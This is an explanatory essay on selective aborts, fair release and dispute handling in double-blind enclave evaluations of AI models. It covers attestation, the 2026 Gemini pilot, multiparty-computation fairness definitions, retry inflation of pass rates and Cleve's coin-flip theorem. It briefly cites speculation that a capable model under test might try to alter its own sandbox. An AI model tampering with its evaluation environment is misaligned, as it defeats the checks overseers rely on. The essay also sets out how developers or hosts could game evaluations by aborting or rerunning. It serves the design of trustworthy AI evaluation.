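# Selective aborts, fair release and dispute adjudication in two-party enclave evaluations

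## How two rivals run an evaluation inside an enclave, and who can stop it

In a two-party enclave evaluation, a developer has its AI model tested without revealing the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), and an evaluator, who wants the result, supplies the test questions without showing them to the developer. Each party loads its secret into an enclave, a sealed environment inside a computer, with memory that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The test runs there, and only the agreed result comes out.

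Both sides have good reasons for secrecy. A test loses its value once its questions leak into a model's training data, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found strong evidence of such leakage for roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator who uses the developer's ordinary online interface shows the developer every question in plain text. The developer's weights took a huge investment to produce and may be dangerous in the wrong hands. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

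Enclaves address secrecy, but they don't guarantee that the test finishes, because whoever runs the computer can turn it off. A developer who suspects that the model is doing badly has a motive to stop the run, and so does an evaluator who would rather have no result than a flattering one. Afterwards, each can blame the other or a crash. An abort is any stop before all parties have the result they were promised, and a selective abort is one that somebody causes because of the actual or likely result.

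### Sealed memory and signed software

An enclave evaluation relies mainly on three cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256 standard. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same one. Two people can therefore check whether they hold the same 500-gigabyte file by comparing 64 characters.

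A digital signature uses a private key *sk*, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have. To sign a message m, the owner computes s = Sign(*sk*, m). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, m, s) to check whether the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message. Nobody without *sk* can produce a valid signature on a new message.

In public-key encryption, anyone can use the public key *pk* to compute c = Enc(*pk*, m), but only the holder of the secret key *sk* can recover m = Dec(*sk*, c). Someone who shares no secret key with the holder can therefore send them a secret over a network that an adversary controls. The adversary can't read the message but can still drop it.

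The enclaves that Trask and colleagues describe, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, rely on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public key. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip also generates a new key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

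The chip destroys the memory key when the enclave stops. This protects confidentiality but complicates disputes, because whoever switches the enclave off also wipes out any unreleased result and any record of how far the run had got, unless the software has already sent a copy elsewhere.

The host is whoever runs the machine that holds the enclave, such as a cloud company or one of the two parties. Encryption keeps the host from reading the enclave's memory, but the host can still shut the enclave down or drop its network traffic.

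That leaves the problem of how a distant party can know what software the enclave is running. The answer is attestation, a statement about the software, signed with a key rooted in the hardware. As the machine starts, each layer of software, from the firmware up through the operating system to the application, computes the hash of the next layer before passing control to it. The resulting report R contains roughly the following, with a signature σ on top:

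R = (h₁, …, hₙ, *pk*ₑ, nonce), σ = Sign(*sk*₍chip₎, R)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the hashes of the layers, and *pk*ₑ is the public key of a pair that the enclave generated at start-up. The nonce is a random number that the checking party has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The checking party verifies σ against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the report contains its nonce, and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If everything matches, it opens an encrypted channel using *pk*ₑ and sends its secret through the host, which cannot read it.

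The comparison is reliable only if the list of expected hashes is correct. Trask and colleagues want every layer built from public source code so that any outsider who repeats the build gets an identical file. A single honest outsider can then expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. The lowest layers, the chip's microcode and security firmware, are closed source, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for those. They also have to trust that the chip maker and the cloud company will not collude against them. Even then, an attestation shows which software is running but does not guarantee that it will be allowed to finish. Theoretical work on how far secure hardware can fix this includes impossibility results.

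### Seven steps from agreement to result

Google DeepMind announced a run of this kind in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Two evaluators tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in turn, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The first was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark. The second was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own prompts for eliciting content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the software through which the parties submit, approve and run their code. *Secure Enclaves for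 AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes OpenMined's 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used only public stand-ins for the secrets, with the old GPT-2 as the model and five questions from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio as the prompts.

The 2026 procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the test questions and the evaluation code. They confirm that both want to go ahead.
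2. One of them launches the enclave, typically on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed hash and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test, with which each can try out its own code. This step is optional.
5. Each party uploads its real secrets and code to the enclave, blacking out the parts of the code that it does not want the other to read.
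6. Each party reviews the other's redacted code and approves it or not. A tool called syft-restrict attests that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both approvals are in, the enclave runs the code and releases the result.

Two details in this list determine who can abort and what they gain by it. In step 2, the party that launches the enclave gains what Trask and colleagues call its one special privilege, "the ability to turn off the enclave". In their teaching example, two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them launches an enclave with a program that compares the two balances, announces the answer and deletes everything. Neither learns the other's balance, but the one who launched the enclave can shut the program down at will.

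The other detail is that when the parties submit their code, they choose whether step 7 gives the result to both of them or only one. If only one receives it, the other must rely on that party to report honestly what the outcome was, and whether there was one at all.

The pilot used an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and an Intel TDX machine on Google Cloud. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, covering hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's outputs and had its own staff assess them. Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined, so it could not directly observe how its model was performing.

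Trask and colleagues do not say which party launched the enclave, but this hardly affects who could stop the run. The enclave ran in the cloud of Google, the developer's parent company, and a host can halt a machine or block its traffic whoever holds the rental account. Trask and colleagues also do not describe any procedure for a run that stops early, such as a deadline, a rule about restarts or a way to find out who was responsible. That omission is understandable in a pilot whose partners all wanted it to succeed and whose purpose was to show that secrets would stay secret, but rivals would need to settle the procedure before anything else.

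Gemini's code contains proprietary components, and the team judged that rebuilding the model from open-source parts alone would take too much engineering work. So not all of the developer's code could be inspected or checked against the list of permitted functions. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders cannot reproduce the builds of Google's enclave operating system, because the builds take private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, and the paper acknowledges that this increases the trust everyone has to place in Google.

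The paper treats these as gaps in the secrecy guarantee, but they are also gaps in how disputes are handled. Code that nobody outside the company has read could, in principle, be written to crash when the answers look bad. The list of permitted functions might not prevent this, because it is meant to block leaks and a deliberate crash sends nothing out. If a run failed and the evaluator complained, part of the evidence about which software had been running would come from the company under suspicion. Nothing suggests that a deliberate crash happened in the pilot.

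### Four points at which a run can stop

What a stop is worth to the person who makes it depends mostly on when it happens. The seven steps give a timeline with four points:

| Point | Who can stop it, and how | What that party can know of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before inputs are loaded (steps 1 to 4) | Either party, by not uploading; the host, by not providing a machine | Only a forecast |
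| During the run (step 7) | The host or the launching party, by shutting down; either party's code, by crashing | Indirect signs, unless the code itself reads the answers |
| After the result exists, before release | The host, by blocking the outgoing message; the launching party, by shutting down | Ideally nothing, if the result is encrypted for its recipient |
| After one side has the result | The side that has it, by keeping quiet; the host, by blocking the other side's copy | Everything, for the side that has it |

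At the first point there is no result yet, but the developer may be able to predict it well. The developer has had the model all along and may have run similar tests in private. The mock test in step 4, or the evaluator's redacted code, may also reveal the subject of the evaluation. If the developer infers that the questions concern, say, bioweapons, and knows the model is weak there, it can withdraw before uploading anything. Refusing approval in step 6 is much the same, except that the secrets are already in the enclave by then.

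Once the run has started, the host still cannot read the answers, but it can watch the machine from outside. It might learn something from how long a run takes, because a model that declines a harmful request usually writes a sentence or two, while one that complies may write pages. It is unclear whether this signal would be strong enough to act on in a real evaluation, and that would depend on how the software schedules the work. Code inside the enclave, whether the evaluator's or the developer's, has better information because it handles the answers directly.

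Some stops in this phase will be neither party's fault, because machines fail. Trask and colleagues also speculate that in future tests of highly capable models on tasks such as hacking, a model might try to alter its own sandbox. The enclave's hash would then no longer match the attestation, and the evaluation would halt at once. From outside, this could look just like a developer deliberately stopping the run, though it might be the most alarming result the test could produce.

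The third point may last only a fraction of a second. The result is complete in the enclave's memory, and no one has seen it. If the software encrypts it for the recipient, the host sees only that the enclave is sending a message. The pilot came close to this arrangement, since only AVERI could decrypt the outputs. The developer's side could have blocked the message but could only have guessed at its contents.

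At the fourth point, at least one side no longer has to guess the result. An evaluator who alone receives it could keep quiet about a good score, or claim that the run failed and ask for another. Sending the result to both parties does not solve this, because the two messages arrive at different times and the host carries both. If the developer is also the host, it can read its own copy and then decide whether to deliver the evaluator's, and if it doesn't, the evaluator sees only a dropped connection.

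### The same arrangement between states

Researchers studying how governments might check each other's compliance with AI agreements have arrived at the same design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers having countries test each other's models inside an enclave that runs only code both have approved. The chip would hash and sign the model's code and weights, so that an inspector could later confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested. Scher and Thiergart regard the technique as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. NVIDIA does not design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks.

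*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a Prover, who owns the models and the chips, and a Verifier, who brings the tests. The output might be limited to a pass or a fail to keep the Verifier's secret questions from extracting too much. Baker and colleagues, too, expect current implementations to be hackable. Chip ownership matters most for aborts because it makes the party under test the host by design, whereas the company pilot left open who would launch the enclave.

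*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor that encrypts and certifies whatever goes in and out. Such a device could assure both sides that an evaluation reveals only its final result. A footnote on remote shutdown points out that the device's owner could block any stop signal, because the owner controls what information reaches the device. The proposed remedy is a licence that expires, so that the device stops working unless it keeps receiving fresh permission. An expiring licence can force a device to stop, but it cannot make an unwilling owner finish an evaluation and release the result, which is what an evaluator needs.

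## What counts as an abort, and what counts as fair release

Since the 1980s, cryptographers in the field of secure multiparty computation have been defining what it means for a joint computation to abort. The field studies how people who distrust each other can compute something together from secret inputs. An enclave evaluation is a computation of this kind, in which the developer's input is a model, the evaluator's input is a set of questions, and the output is the model's score.

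### What an imagined trusted party would do

The definitions start from an ideal world in which everyone hands their secrets to an incorruptible third person, who does the computing and reports back. A real protocol counts as secure if a cheat can do no more harm in it than in that ideal world. Cohen, Haitner and colleagues (2021), in *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation*, set out the ideal world step by step. With a cheating developer and an honest evaluator, it runs like this:

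1. Both send their inputs to the trusted party. The cheat may send any model it likes.
2. The developer may call the computation off (an early abort). Everyone then receives the symbol ⊥, meaning "no result".
3. Otherwise the trusted party computes the result and gives the developer its output first.
4. Having seen that output, the developer may still call the computation off (a late abort), in which case the evaluator receives ⊥.
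5. If the developer lets it continue, the evaluator receives its output.

Security with abort allows a cheating party to abort either before or after it learns the result. Fairness allows an abort only before, so a cheating party that learns the result cannot keep it from the others. Guaranteed output delivery, which Cohen and colleagues also call full security, allows neither kind of abort.

More formally, a protocol π gives one of these guarantees for a function f if, for every adversary A attacking the real protocol, there is an adversary S in the ideal world such that

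REAL(π, A, x) ≈ IDEALₜᵧₚₑ(f, S, x)

for all inputs x. The "type" is abort, fair or full. Each side of the formula records what the honest parties end up with and what the adversary reports, and ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two records apart. Suppose a protocol claims fairness, but a developer finds a way to read the score and then suppress the evaluator's copy. The real record now contains an informed cheat and an empty-handed evaluator. The ideal world with fairness never produces that combination, so the claim is false.

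Most protocols guarantee something weaker than fairness when half or more of the participants may cheat, which includes the two-party case with one cheat. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) notes that complete fairness is impossible for computation in general. Bartusek, Bergamaschi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Communication Complexity of Secure Multi-Party Computation With Aborts*, call security with abort the de facto standard when most parties may be dishonest. Adding special hardware doesn't automatically provide a stronger guarantee. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a hardware design that stops a malicious host from tampering with data or extracting results too early, but it still offers only security with abort.

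The value of a late abort depends on who is due to receive the score. If only the evaluator is due to receive it, as in Google DeepMind's pilot, the developer's output in step 3 is empty, so the developer gains nothing by waiting until step 4 to abort. Security with abort then protects the evaluator about as well as fairness would. None of these definitions covers an evaluator who hides a score it dislikes, because that happens after the protocol has ended.

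A fair protocol can differ from one that guarantees delivery by a single round. In *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, Cohen and Lindell take any protocol that guarantees delivery and add an opening round in which every party must send "OK". Any party can then stop the protocol by staying silent, but only before learning anything, so the protocol remains fair but no longer guarantees delivery. The 2026 enclave procedure has such a round, because the code runs only once both parties have approved it, so it would offer fairness at most, even on a machine that nobody could switch off.

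Cohen and Lindell treat fairness and guaranteed delivery as equivalent for two parties. If one party quits a fair protocol, the other can choose a default input on the quitter's behalf and finish the computation alone. That may be reasonable in an auction, where a missing bid can count as zero, but in an evaluation the missing input is the model. An evaluator who substitutes a default, say GPT-2, gets an accurate score for the wrong model. The formal guarantee holds, but the evaluator learns nothing useful. Step 1 leaves a similar gap, since a cheating developer may submit a tamer model than the one it sells. Guaranteed delivery is useful only if the result is for the particular model under test, so the parties have to commit to that model beforehand, for example by publishing its hash.

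### Two meanings of "selective abort"

*Secure Multi-Party Computation without Agreement* (Goldwasser and Lindell, 2005) introduced the guarantee that Bartusek and colleagues call "selective abort". Goldwasser and Lindell dropped the requirement in earlier definitions that all honest parties succeed or fail together, so one honest party may receive its output while another gets ⊥ (abort). In their method for sending a message to a group, each recipient forwards what it received to all the others and aborts if it sees two conflicting versions. A cheating party can arrange for only some recipients to see a conflict, so only those abort.

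A selective abort, in this sense, leaves some honest parties without an output while others receive theirs. It requires at least two honest parties, so it cannot happen between one cheating developer and one honest evaluator. It could happen if a regulator were also due a copy of the score and only the regulator's copy went missing.

*Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (Shang and Chen, 2026) uses "selective abort" differently, with "selective" describing which results survive. A randomness beacon publishes unpredictable numbers, which blockchains use to run lotteries and choose validators. If the party that computes a number can choose whether to publish it, that party can discard unfavourable results and force new rounds until a favourable number appears.

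Evaluations need the second meaning, broadened to any abort made because of the actual or expected result. This covers a developer who aborts once and never returns, as well as one who keeps trying.

### Informed and blind aborts

Motives are hard to prove, so it helps to ask what the person who stopped the run knew. An abort is result-blind if that person had no information about the result, and result-informed if they had some. Blind aborts have a useful statistical property, which is that they are equally likely whatever the score would have been:

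P(stop | the run would pass) = P(stop | the run would fail)

An informed abort isn't always selective. An engineer who has just seen a terrible score may shut the machine down for an unrelated reason, such as a fire in the building.

Suppose a developer's private tests point to a fail, so it withdraws the day before the evaluation. Fairness permits this, because it only forbids stopping after learning something from the computation itself. The abort is still informed and selective, because the developer acted on good information about the result. Encryption inside the enclave cannot prevent such an abort, because the developer got that information beforehand from its own tests.

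A host that watches the machine from outside is a less clear case. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals average 50 words and harmful answers average 500, with a standard deviation of 300 for the harmful answers. Over 400 prompts, a model that gives harmful answers 18% of the time writes about 52,400 words, and one that does so 20% of the time writes about 56,000. Random variation in the length of the harmful answers gives the total a standard deviation of roughly 2,700 words. Turning six refusals into harmful answers would change the total by the same amount, and would change the score by 1.5 percentage points.

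A host that could measure the total and knew those averages could therefore estimate the score to within 1.5 points about two-thirds of the time. A developer acting as host might well know the averages from its own tests. The estimate would be too rough to distinguish 17.9% from 18.1%, but it would usually be enough to recognise 23%. If the host stops the run because of this estimate, the abort is informed even though the host never decrypted anything. Padding all the answers to one length and fixing the running time would prevent the host from making the estimate, but would waste computation.

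A real power cut doesn't depend on the score. But if the developer can choose between restarting and walking away when the power returns, it makes that choice with everything it knows about its model, so a refusal to restart could be selective.

### What discarded runs do to a score

Suppose a model passes if it breaks the rules on at most 18% of prompts, and the developer's model has a true rate of 20%. Each run uses 400 fresh prompts, so the measured rate varies around 20% with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The limit is one standard error below the true rate, so a single run passes about 16% of the time.

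Now let the developer discard up to four failures and try again. It fails only if all five runs do, so its chance of passing is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58

The developer hasn't tampered with any individual run, and the attestation from the successful run would be genuine. If all five runs counted, the standard error over the 2,000 prompts would be about 0.9 points, and the model would pass only about 1% of the time.

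Retrying helps most when a model is close to the limit. A model that breaks the rules on 24% of prompts passes about one run in 400, and five attempts raise its chance of passing at least once to only about 1%. Its developer has more to gain from preventing any result.

An evaluator could do the same in reverse, by discarding passes. A model with a true rate of 16% fails a single run about 14% of the time, but an evaluator who can discard up to four passes gets a failing result about 52% of the time.

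Blind aborts don't have this effect. If power cuts had aborted the first four runs, the 20% model would still pass the fifth only 16% of the time. The cuts waste time, and they also waste questions if the prompts can't be reused.

Some accidental crashes can still bias the result. Suppose long harmful answers tend to exhaust the machine's memory, so that crashes interrupt 30% of the runs that would have failed and 10% of those that would have passed. Rerunning after every crash would then raise the model's chance of passing from 16% to nearly 20%, even though nobody had cheated or seen a score.

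Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, provides evidence of what developers do when they can choose which scores to publish. Visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 counting the vision leaderboard.

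Even if all the versions are equally good, choosing the best score inflates it. If version k gets a measured score sₖ that includes some random error, and the developer tests at least two versions, then

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[sₖ]

where E means the average over many repetitions. Singh and colleagues tried this out by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the leaderboard's operators. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

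The operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It also correctly points out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error, which are around 20 points either way. But a developer who publishes only the higher of two such scores makes use of that error.

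The paper and LMArena disagree mainly about the size of the effect. The paper reports inconsistent simulated gains, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrived. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

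Meta's 27 versions show that a developer can make many attempts when the rules let it choose what to publish. They don't prove that Meta buried 26 bad results, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores. The versions may also have differed in quality, in which case choosing the best was partly ordinary product development.

LMArena's strongest argument, that fresh votes remove the bias over time, is weaker for enclave evaluations, because votes arrive every day but secret questions are scarce and an evaluation may end with the first pass. LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The equivalent for an enclave would be a final run, on fresh prompts, that nobody could discard. The 20% model would pass that run only 16% of the time. Singh and colleagues want to ban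 all retraction of scores after submission. A similar rule for enclaves would need the parties to fix a limit on reruns in advance.

At the start of their paper, Trask and colleagues cite the 27 versions as an example of "benchmark hacking". Their enclave stops a developer from training on the questions, but by itself it would not stop a developer who could abort and repeat runs from choosing the best score.

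### When nobody learns the result

Cryptographic fairness would prevent part of this abuse, because a developer can't quietly discard bad scores if it never sees a score that the evaluator doesn't also get. But fairness also holds when neither party learns anything. That outcome is usually harmless for two people exchanging signatures on a contract, because both are back where they started. But the developer of a noncompliant model would much rather have no result than a fail, and fairness allows that outcome.

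Goldwasser and Lindell write that under complete fairness an adversary can "conduct a denial of service attack, but nothing else". In an evaluation, a denial of service may be all the adversary wants. In Cohen and Lindell's example of "mental poker", a card game played using a cryptographic protocol, a player who is dealt a bad hand can abort unless the protocol guarantees output delivery.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluation is for. Two companies that test each other's models out of curiosity may need only fairness. Readers of a published score need to know that it isn't the best of several runs, so every completed run has to count. They can tolerate an occasional missing result.

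A developer that needs a pass before it can release a model gains nothing by stopping the run. An evaluator with a grudge, or a host that competes with the developer, may be tempted to stop it instead, because the model stays off the market if the test never finishes.

Inspections of models already in use, including treaty inspections, are harder. The model stays in service while there is no result, so every failed run helps a developer with something to hide. These inspections need either guaranteed delivery of the result or a penalty for aborting a run. If the purpose is to find out whether a model can help somebody build a bioweapon, even a severe penalty is only a partial substitute for the result, because the inspectors still wouldn't know what the model can do.

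A consequence has to be large to work. Suppose a pass is worth B to the developer, a published fail costs it H, and an unexplained stop costs it C. If the developer expects to pass with probability p, it does better by stopping whenever

pB − (1 − p)H < −C

To deter the stop, C must be at least (1 − p)H − pB, which is 0.68H when p = 0.16 and B = H. For a developer who is certain to fail, p is zero, so C must be at least H, the loss from a fail. Shang and Chen apply a similar test to randomness beacons, calling one economically secure only if no attack has a positive expected profit.

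A penalty that size would apply equally to a developer whose machine had lost power. Avoiding that requires identifiable abort, the guarantee that when a run fails, the honest parties learn who caused the failure.

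## Why two parties alone cannot guarantee a fair result

Penalties and blame would matter much less if the developer and the evaluator could use a protocol in which neither gains by stopping early. No such two-party protocol exists for computations in general. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved this for one of the simplest joint tasks, in which two parties try to agree on a random bit.

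### The last useful message

Two parties on a network can't exchange items at exactly the same moment. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner point out in *Fair Exchange* that a delivery consists of many bits and takes time, so either side can break it off midway. Some message must therefore be the last one with new information, and its sender, having already received everything it will get, can withhold it.

An informal argument supports this. If withholding the last message does the recipient no harm, the message is unnecessary and the parties can remove it from the protocol. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message in turn, until none are left. But two parties who exchange no messages can't compute anything together, so in any working protocol, withholding some message must harm its recipient.

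The flaw is that messages can be slightly useful. Deleting one message that improves the recipient's position by a tenth of a percent does almost no harm, but deleting a thousand of them ruins the protocol. A designer might spread the result over so many messages that withholding any one of them gains almost nothing. The party left behind may also be able to make a good guess from the messages it has already received. A valid proof has to cover every such scheme, including those nobody has invented yet, and establish how much a cheating party can still gain under the best of them.

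### Cleve's theorem

Suppose the evaluator has two sets of questions, one easier than the other, and the parties want to pick a set at random. Neither trusts the other to toss the coin, so they toss it together by exchanging messages. The protocol has r rounds, and in each round the evaluator sends a message and the developer replies. At the end each party outputs a bit, 0 or 1. The bias of a bit x is the distance between its probability of being 0 and one half:

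bias(x) = |Pr[x = 0] − ½|

If two honest parties end up with the same bit with probability at least ½ + ε, for some ε above zero, then one of the parties has an efficient strategy that gives the other's bit a bias of at least

ε / (4r + 1)

When honest parties always agree, ε is ½ and the bias is at least 1/(8r + 2). In a 3-round protocol, one of the parties can move the coin from 50% to at least 53.8%. With 100 rounds, the shift is still at least about 0.12 percentage points. Cryptographers usually want an attacker's advantage to be about as small as the chance of guessing a 128-bit key, which is 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. Reducing the bias to that level would take at least 4 × 10³⁷ rounds.

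A cheating party needs hardly more computing power than an honest one, since it runs the honest program and only chooses when to stop. Stronger encryption doesn't help, because the attack doesn't involve breaking encryption.

### Why some message must tempt its sender

Cleve's proof uses the bit that each party would output if the other suddenly went silent, since an honest party must still output something. This bit is the party's backup value (Cleve calls it a default output). Each party can compute its own backup at any point, and each incoming message may change it.

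Suppose the messages are numbered from 1 to 2r, and let qₘ be the probability that the two backups match after m messages. Before the first message the parties have shared nothing, so their backups are independent. If the developer's backup is a fair coin at that stage, the two match with probability q₀ = ½. After the last message the backups are the two outputs, which match with probability at least ½ + ε. Together, the 2r messages must therefore raise the probability of a match by at least ε.

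Now take any single message. Its sender knows its own backup, v, before sending. The recipient's backup is w if the message never comes and w′ if it does. A sender who wants the recipient to output 1 can follow a simple rule, which is to send the message and then quit if v is 1, and to quit without sending it if v is 0. The recipient then outputs 1 with probability

Pr[v = 1 and w′ = 1] + Pr[v = 0 and w = 1]

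A sender who wants a 0 reverses the rule and succeeds with probability

Pr[v = 0 and w′ = 0] + Pr[v = 1 and w = 0]

Add the two lines together. The first terms sum to the probability that v matches w′, which is qₘ. The second terms sum to the probability that v differs from w, which is 1 − qₘ₋₁. The total is

1 + (qₘ − qₘ₋₁)

If quitting gave no advantage, each rule would succeed half the time and their success rates would add up to exactly 1. The combined gain from the two rules is therefore the amount by which this message raises the chance of a match. A message that makes the recipient more likely to agree with the sender always lets the sender bias the result, because the sender can predict fairly well which result the message will favor and can withhold it when it wants the other one.

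There are 2r messages and two rules for each, so there are 4r ways to cheat. Cleve adds one more, in which the evaluator never sends anything, to cover protocols where the developer's first backup is already biased. When the gains from all 4r + 1 strategies are added, the intermediate values of q cancel and the total is at least ε. The average gain is therefore at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one strategy gains that much or more.

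The proof doesn't identify which party can cheat or at which message. That depends on the protocol.

### Three coins

Cleve also describes a protocol that limits the damage. In a three-round version, the developer first picks three random bits and sends them to the evaluator, each encrypted under its own key. In each round, the evaluator sends a random bit, and the developer replies with the key to the developer's bit for that round. The round's coin is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The result is the majority of the three coins. If the developer fails to send a valid key, the evaluator replaces the developer's remaining bits with random ones and finishes alone.

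The evaluator can't do much mischief, since it has to send its bit before it can read the developer's. But the developer knows each coin as soon as the evaluator's bit arrives, one message before the evaluator does. Say a result of 1 selects the easier questions. The developer's plan is to quit at the first 0:

- Half the time the first coin is 0. The developer quits, the evaluator tosses three fresh coins, and the result is 1 with probability ½.
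- A quarter of the time the first coin is 1 and the second is 0. The developer quits, the evaluator keeps the first coin and tosses two more, and the result is 1 with probability ¾.
- A quarter of the time the first two coins are both 1, and the developer has already won.

Altogether the developer gets the easy questions with probability

½ × ½ + ¼ × ¾ + ¼ × 1 = 11/16

or about 69%. No other quitting rule does better. The bias of 3/16 is far above the 1/26 that the theorem guarantees, so this protocol is some way from the best that anyone could hope for.

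Quitting in three runs out of four would look suspicious. A more patient developer could quit only when the first two coins differ and the third is about to come up 0. That happens in one run out of four and still raises the chance of easy questions to 62.5%.

This advantage comes from the backups. If either party goes silent, the other keeps the coins it knows and tosses the rest itself.

| Latest message | Coins the evaluator knows | Coins the developer knows | Chance that the backups match |
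|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 1/2 |
| Evaluator's 1st | None | First | 1/2 |
| Developer's 1st | First | First | 5/8 |
| Evaluator's 2nd | First | First two | 5/8 |
| Developer's 2nd | First two | First two | 3/4 |
| Evaluator's 3rd | First two | All three | 3/4 |
| Developer's 3rd | All three | All three | 1 |

The chance of a match rises only after a message from the developer, so only the developer can cheat. The last key raises the chance by 25 percentage points. By symmetry, the rule for getting a 1 and the rule for getting a 0 each account for half of this increase, or 12.5 points, which is the patient developer's gain.

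With more rounds, each coin is less likely to decide the majority, and the bias falls roughly in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of rounds. Later protocols reduce the bias to the order of 1/r, which matches Cleve's lower bound.

### From coins to other computations

Any method for computing every function fairly would also give the parties a fair coin toss. Each party would put in a random bit, and they would use the method to compute the XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are the same. As long as one party is honest, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other puts in.

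XOR has no fair two-party protocol, so no general method can compute every function fairly between two parties. If XOR had such a protocol, two parties could use it to toss a coin by each entering a random bit. A party that cheated by stopping early would do so before learning anything about the output, and the honest party would then toss its own fair coin. The result would be a coin with practically no bias after a manageable number of rounds, which Cleve's theorem rules out.

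Beimel, Omri and Orlov (2018), in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness*, note that two parties can compute some functions with complete fairness, so the theorem doesn't rule it out for every possible test. The theorem also applies only to results that both parties are due to receive.

Adding participants helps only if most of them are honest. Cleve extended the theorem to larger groups by splitting the group in two and treating each half as a single player. He showed that half the members, acting together, can bias the outcome for another member. When fewer than half are dishonest, protocols with negligible bias exist under standard cryptographic assumptions.

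### Exchanging signatures and other items

A separate line of research asked how two parties could swap things they already have, such as signatures on a contract. Even and Yacobi proved an impossibility result for this problem in 1980. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) describes the result in terms of two requirements. Viability means that each party has the other's signature at the end of a proper run. Concurrency means that nobody can get an honest party's signature without giving up their own. Even and Yacobi showed that a protocol can't meet both requirements if a single message takes the recipient from being unable to compute even one bit of the signature to being able to compute all of it.

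The result depends on that sudden jump. It applies to an enclave that sends each side a finished score in one encrypted message, but not to a protocol that releases signatures a little at a time. Even and colleagues' own protocol uses gradual release to keep the two sides about equally far from a complete signature, provided that they have roughly equal computing power. Cleve's theorem also covers gradual release, because his proof applies however the protocol spreads its information over the messages.

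Pagnia and Gärtner gave a broader result in a 1999 technical report, *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange Without a Trusted Third Party*. They related fair exchange to consensus, the problem of getting several machines to agree on one value. Consensus cannot be guaranteed on a network with unlimited delays if even one machine may crash.

In their later survey with Vogt, Pagnia and colleagues assume a network on which every message eventually arrives but may take any length of time. A party waiting on such a network can't tell whether its partner has quit or the connection is slow. With a fixed timeout it may abandon an honest partner, but without one it may wait forever. An evaluator has the same problem when the connection goes silent.

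Guaranteed delivery times don't remove the obstacle. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that on a synchronous network, where delays have a known limit, participants who may behave maliciously can't exchange items fairly unless there is an identified process that all of them trust beforehand. In Cleve's model, too, the parties communicate in rounds and each message arrives on time.

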